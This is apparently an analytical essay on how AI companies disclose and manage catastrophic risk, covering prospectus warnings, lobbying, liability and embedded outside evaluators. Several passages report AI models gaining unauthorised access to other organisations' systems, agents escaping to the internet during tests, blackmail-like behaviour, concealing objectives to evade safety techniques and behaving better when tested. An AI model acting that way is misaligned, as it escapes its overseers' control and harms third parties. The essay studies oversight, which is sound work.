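Amodei risks embarrassment if he exaggerates in a speech, but people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misleads them about an important fact or omits one. They needn't prove that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive and most of the directors sign the filing and can be personally liable. This is why The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk until it had to discuss it in a prospectus.

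However, shareholders sue companies for leaving out risks, and almost never for including remote ones. Wang (2026) explains in a report on SpaceX's offering that risk factors inform investors but also shield the company from later claims. A careful lawyer will therefore list every risk she can think of. Anthropic's lawyers would have been especially likely to list extinction because the company's employees had discussed it on television and social media.

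A rough calculation shows how little the sentence reveals. Suppose an investor starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic's directors believe in the danger and that they don't. Directors who believed in it would approve the warning in, say, 95 per cent of cases. Sceptical directors with cautious lawyers might approve it in 80 per cent. After reading the warning, the investor should put the chance that they believe it at

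0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent.

The warning has moved her by only four percentage points.

Anthropic's statements about events that had already happened are more valuable, because a company can get into trouble for describing a known event as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a charge that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Nolan reports that it also said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The directors had to approve these passages,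 so the filing is good evidence that Anthropic's decision-makers knew of the problems, whereas similar knowledge of the O-rings never reached NASA's decision-makers.

The length of Anthropic's risk section is weaker evidence than it looks. By Ortutay's count for the Associated Press, it took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent at SpaceX. Mills puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public in 2012. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers threaten human survival. Modern prospectuses are long, and much of Anthropic's covered matters such as data centres, large customers and the loss of key staff.

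Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects instead that Anthropic's prospectus described harm to the world only as something that might cost its shareholders money. He wants the company to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else, and has compiled a register of 103 AI risks it could start from. The prospectus does not mention, for example, that people who rely on AI may lose their own skills. He is right that it leaves out most harm to others, but that is because the law asks for risks to the investment. Anthropic came close to admitting the gap when it warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, in which case the victims would bear much of the loss themselves.

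### What the other companies have filed

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, went public in June. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called its prospectus one of the fullest accounts yet of the legal problems of running a frontier AI business. In the prospectus, SpaceX warned investors that its Grok chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could attract regulators' attention and damage its reputation, and it had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

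Those are defects in a current product. According to Mills, Anthropic was the first company in modern times to warn investors about threats to humanity's existence, so SpaceX evidently had not done so four months earlier. Yet Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20 per cent, which is within the range Amodei has given. Their companies told investors very different things despite the leaders' similar views. Either risk factors reflect a company's image and its lawyers' habits more than its leader's beliefs, or Musk takes his own figure less seriously than Amodei takes his.

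OpenAI will provide a better comparison. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed a confidential draft in June, but Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the offering is now expected in 2027. Anthropic's example will make it harder for OpenAI's lawyers to leave extinction out, so including it will reveal little about the company's sincerity. The incidents OpenAI describes will reveal more, as will whether it tells investors that it may stop training models when safety requires it.

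### What they lobbied for

A company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe might be expected to support laws against causing one, even if those laws burdened it. California's Senate Bill 1047 tested this in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly every start-up. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, undergo outside audits, and have good reason to think the model would not help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

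OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he stopped short of endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it in September 2024.

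This is evidence against the theory that the companies wanted heavy regulation to crush small rivals. The bill would have applied almost only to them and their richest competitors, and most of them opposed it. It might have hurt start-ups indirectly. They worried that Meta would stop giving its models away if it could be held liable for what others did with them. But Meta made that argument against the bill, and it had never warned of extinction.

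The result also gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's leaders were sincere. Sixteen months earlier, Altman and Hassabis had compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. They may have honestly objected to the details, or thought a patchwork of state laws would work badly, but then they should have pressed equally hard for a strong federal law, and there is little sign that they did. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the government.

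Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill, but asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements instead. By Anthropic's own account, the law mostly required what it and other frontier companies already did, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it and stood to gain hardly any advantage over OpenAI or Google.

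Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that it was too broad and that large fines for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to that December, which dropped the ban and was closer to California's law.

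Anthropic differed most from its rivals over federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed senators to agree. Amodei argued against the proposal in The New York Times, calling a ten-year ban "far too blunt". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

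### What they spent on elections

Federal lobbying costs these companies fairly little. Meta spent about $26 million on it in 2025, on many subjects besides AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. The larger sums went to groups that try to influence elections. These were the main ones by February 2026:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, and others | Leading the Future | More than $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules in place of state laws |
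| Meta | Its own state election groups | $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future about $25 million, and another $25 million to a group that supports Trump. They gave as individuals, so the donations don't show what OpenAI's board or staff wanted. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

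By these figures, opponents of state regulation had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. Public First Action had other donors too, so the gap between the two sides was smaller than that. Even so, if the AI industry as a whole were using fear to bring about strict regulation, it would be strange for the industry to spend so much more on preventing such regulation.

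Anthropic may have spent its $20 million because it wants safer AI, or because it wants rules that suit a business already known for safety. One way to tell would be to watch how it responds to a law that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit on using AI to do AI research, which its core plan depends on. Amodei has called for limits on the pace of AI development, so Congress could test whether he means it by writing a bill to impose them.

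Brockman's position is harder to reconcile, because nine months after these donations became public, he and Altman proposed limits that every leading company would have to follow. He may think that only national or international limits can work, and that state laws interfere with them. If so, he could ask Leading the Future to support candidates who would put such limits into federal law.

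## Would regulation or outside scrutiny make companies understand the risks better?

A law can change what AI companies know about risks as well as what they may do. A company required to publish a risk assessment has to get someone to carry one out, and liability for harm gives it a reason to find out how much harm it might cause. Outside evaluators and accidents can also reveal risks its staff had missed. AI companies have faced most of these pressures for only a year or two, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

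### Duties to assess and publish

In 1986 the US Congress required factories to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released each year. The law didn't require them to release less. But some executives had never seen the total for their own company, and in 1988 the head of Monsanto responded to the first figures by promising to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. Reported releases nationwide fell by almost half between 1988 and 1995. But in 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the reports implied.

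The AI laws work the same way. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal models, which they can't do unless somebody has assessed those risks. New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

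The European Union is more specific about what companies should look for. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to examine four risks from their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. They must explore how a model behaves as well as running fixed tests, use outside evaluators in most cases, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

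Much of what the companies file is confidential. California exempts the summaries of internal risks from its public-records law, and the EU's model reports go to officials. The public can read the safety frameworks, which largely restate policies the companies already had.

A company's framework may require little of it, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. If a company can wait until after a release to explain what its rule meant, the rule won't make it learn much about the risks beforehand.

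### Paperwork without inquiry

METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been right.

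The public version of Anthropic's next report, in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two, but left out the company's doubt about that claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Both estimates were consistent with the public claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

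So somebody at Anthropic had looked into the question and written down how uncertain the answer was. Producing the report seems to have done more to make the company think than to inform outsiders.

Medical research suggests one way to make a disclosure rule produce more inquiry. Since 2000, researchers running large clinical trials in the United States have had to register in advance what they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large publicly funded trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials from before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 from afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, but registration meant that researchers could no longer pick out a favourable result and present it as what they had been testing. A similar rule for AI would require a company to register its test questions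 and pass mark before testing a model. The company could still drop a question that turned out to be unfair, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Making companies pay for harm

In the hypothetical race between Alder and Birch, each company raced partly because it considered only its own losses from a catastrophe. Liability law makes a company pay for some of other people's losses too. This gives it a reason to learn how its products could hurt people, so that it can avoid having to pay.

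Companies respond to legal liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that the affected subsidiaries then released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic chemicals, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose that a company worth $500 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. For society, the precaution is worth

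$5 trillion × 1/1,000 = $5 billion,

which is well above its cost. But the most the company could lose is $500 billion, so for its shareholders the precaution is worth only

$500 billion × 1/1,000 = $0.5 billion.

Unless the company were worth at least $2 trillion, it would do better financially to skip the precaution, even under the threat of a lawsuit. That threat would not deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

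Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous practices. It wouldn't help with a disaster too large for insurers to cover, which Anthropic's prospectus said was possible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would in effect pay in advance for harm too large for them to compensate afterwards. But a judge would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more.

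### Why liability can reward not looking

A company's research into the dangers of its own products can become the best evidence against it. A leaked slide from Meta's research on teenage girls and body image hurt the company, whereas a competitor that had not studied teenagers would have had no such slide to leak.

A simplified example shows when this makes ignorance pay. A company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. If it releases a flawed model, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident and a lawsuit. A court will award $1 billion if the company didn't know about the flaw, and $5 billion if it knew. Leaving aside the cost of the investigation, the company can expect to pay:

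| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $30 million |
| Investigates and releases the model anyway | 0.3 × 0.1 × $5 billion = $150 million |
| Investigates and repairs any flaw | 0.3 × the cost of the repair |

The company saves money by investigating if a repair costs less than $100 million, but otherwise does better not to look. Liability therefore encourages research into problems that are cheap to fix and discourages research into problems that might require retraining or abandoning a model, such as a model deceiving its testers.

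Some companies seem to have reasoned this way. In 1985 a lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson suggested labelling sensitive scientific files "deadwood" and moving them out of the country. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after the 2021 leaks the company's lawyers had screened research on children's safety in virtual reality and sometimes blocked it. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved many studies on the safety of young users.

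Courts can weaken the incentive not to investigate by treating a company that failed to look as harshly as one that knew. If the company in the example also faced $5 billion when it hadn't investigated, it would gain by investigating as long as a repair cost less than $500 million. A revised EU directive, due to apply to software from 9 December 2026, moves in this direction. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it failed to do so.

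American aviation rules protect some safety reports and investigations from being used in legal cases. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has received more than two million reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Lawyers also can't use the official conclusions of accident investigators in a claim for damages, though victims can sue using other evidence. An AI law could protect safety research in the same way, but if the protection were too broad, a company could hide almost any embarrassing document by calling it safety research.

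### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also behave better when it detects a test. The danger can also lie in the company's own procedures, for example if its monitors don't cover all the agents it runs.

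Evaluators also had little control over what the public learned. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say on which of the evaluators' results appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access to its systems similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Anthropic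 was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own assessment |
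| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's terms don't allow a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, but it would be a problem if the company could hold back a report until after it had released the model.

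Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial of such access. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and select internal tests. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests to see more, and Transluce will report any it refuses. OpenAI also vets the staff, but it isn't paying Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. This could matter more for OpenAI's understanding than the public report, because it lets evaluators reach the board without relying on the managers whose work they are judging.

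Transluce itself says this is not the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Employees know where the problems are, so these rules could keep an evaluator from learning what to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

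Gyges (2026) criticizes METR's independence more bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in its reviews, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But both disagreements were about reports, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to one that threatened a major release.

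An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for smoke and dust, when 59 per cent actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported far more accurately, and their factories polluted less. AI evaluators, unlike these auditors, publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, but a law could still have a public body choose and pay them.

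The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 also shows the limits of access. The bank's supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, and they had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had acted too slowly on what they did know.

Evaluators could discover things a company didn't know, or they could only tell the public what the company already knew. METR's review of the August report partly did the latter, because Anthropic had already written down its doubts. Researchers could test whether embedded evaluators teach a company anything by counting how many of their serious findings were not in its internal records before they arrived.

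### What the July incident changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company without authorisation. Altman had warned about superhuman AI since 2015, but Axios reports that he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI's officials "were caught unaware", although they had known the general argument about AI risk for years and the breach happened in their own tests.

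The incident quickly changed what OpenAI did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI pauses training for two weeks |
| 18 August | It announces closer monitoring, with some of its largest planned training runs still on hold |
| 1 September | It publishes a post on safeguards for its next model, Astra |
| 20 September | Another agent under test reaches the internet without permission |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |

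The dates of the pauses and the second escape come from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, and the date of the Astra post comes from OpenAI's *Security* news page. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitored all its training runs and had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources away from training. He said the earlier escapes came from a cluster of tests in May and June that used procedures OpenAI had since dropped. The September escape showed that replacing those procedures had not been enough to prevent another.

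OpenAI's disclosure of the incident also prompted its competitor Anthropic to investigate its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, but it admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic paused some tests and the riskier parts of its training, and had resumed most of that training by the end of August.

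The halts lasted weeks, but the extra monitoring and the change in what leaders say have lasted longer. At the end of November Altman was still arguing for common limits on AI's capabilities. It is uncertain how much of this would survive a year without incidents. NASA made many changes after losing Challenger and still lost Columbia. The American nuclear industry did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within a year the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decade. The institute kept inspecting after the memory of the accident had faded, and a poor rating could raise a company's insurance costs.

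### The case against relying on regulation

Officials usually know less than the companies they oversee. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. Even expert regulators can fall behind. A 2020 congressional investigation found that the US aviation regulator had left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's safety approval to Boeing's own staff and had not properly understood the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

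But a regulator doesn't always need to know more than the company. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. She didn't know that it caused severe birth defects, but she thought the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors elsewhere discovered the harm. This worked because the company had to show that the drug was safe before selling it, whereas the state AI laws mostly let a company publish its assessment and go ahead. However, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the tougher drug law passed after the thalidomide case had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans.

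Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. California's law applies only above a set amount of training computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less. Companies also struggle to keep their own thresholds current. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August, after deciding that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In California, a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, but legislators must agree to them.

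A fixed test can also be gamed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Regulators missed this for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The case therefore supports both scepticism about fixed rules and the use of independent evaluators. Most of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed took a similar position, favouring transparency but disagreeing about regulatory red lines.

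Rules can also protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. After the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites shared visitors' data with fewer outside technology firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the market for those firms' services became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining ground on smaller firms. California's AI law reduces this risk by placing its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. But exempting small companies means that a start-up with a dangerous model would face less scrutiny than Google.

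The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws don't think legislation will be fast enough on its own. In September, Bores and colleagues called on the companies to immediately negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI, with outsiders able to verify that each one follows it. The framework could take effect sooner than a new law, but the companies would choose what the outsiders check.
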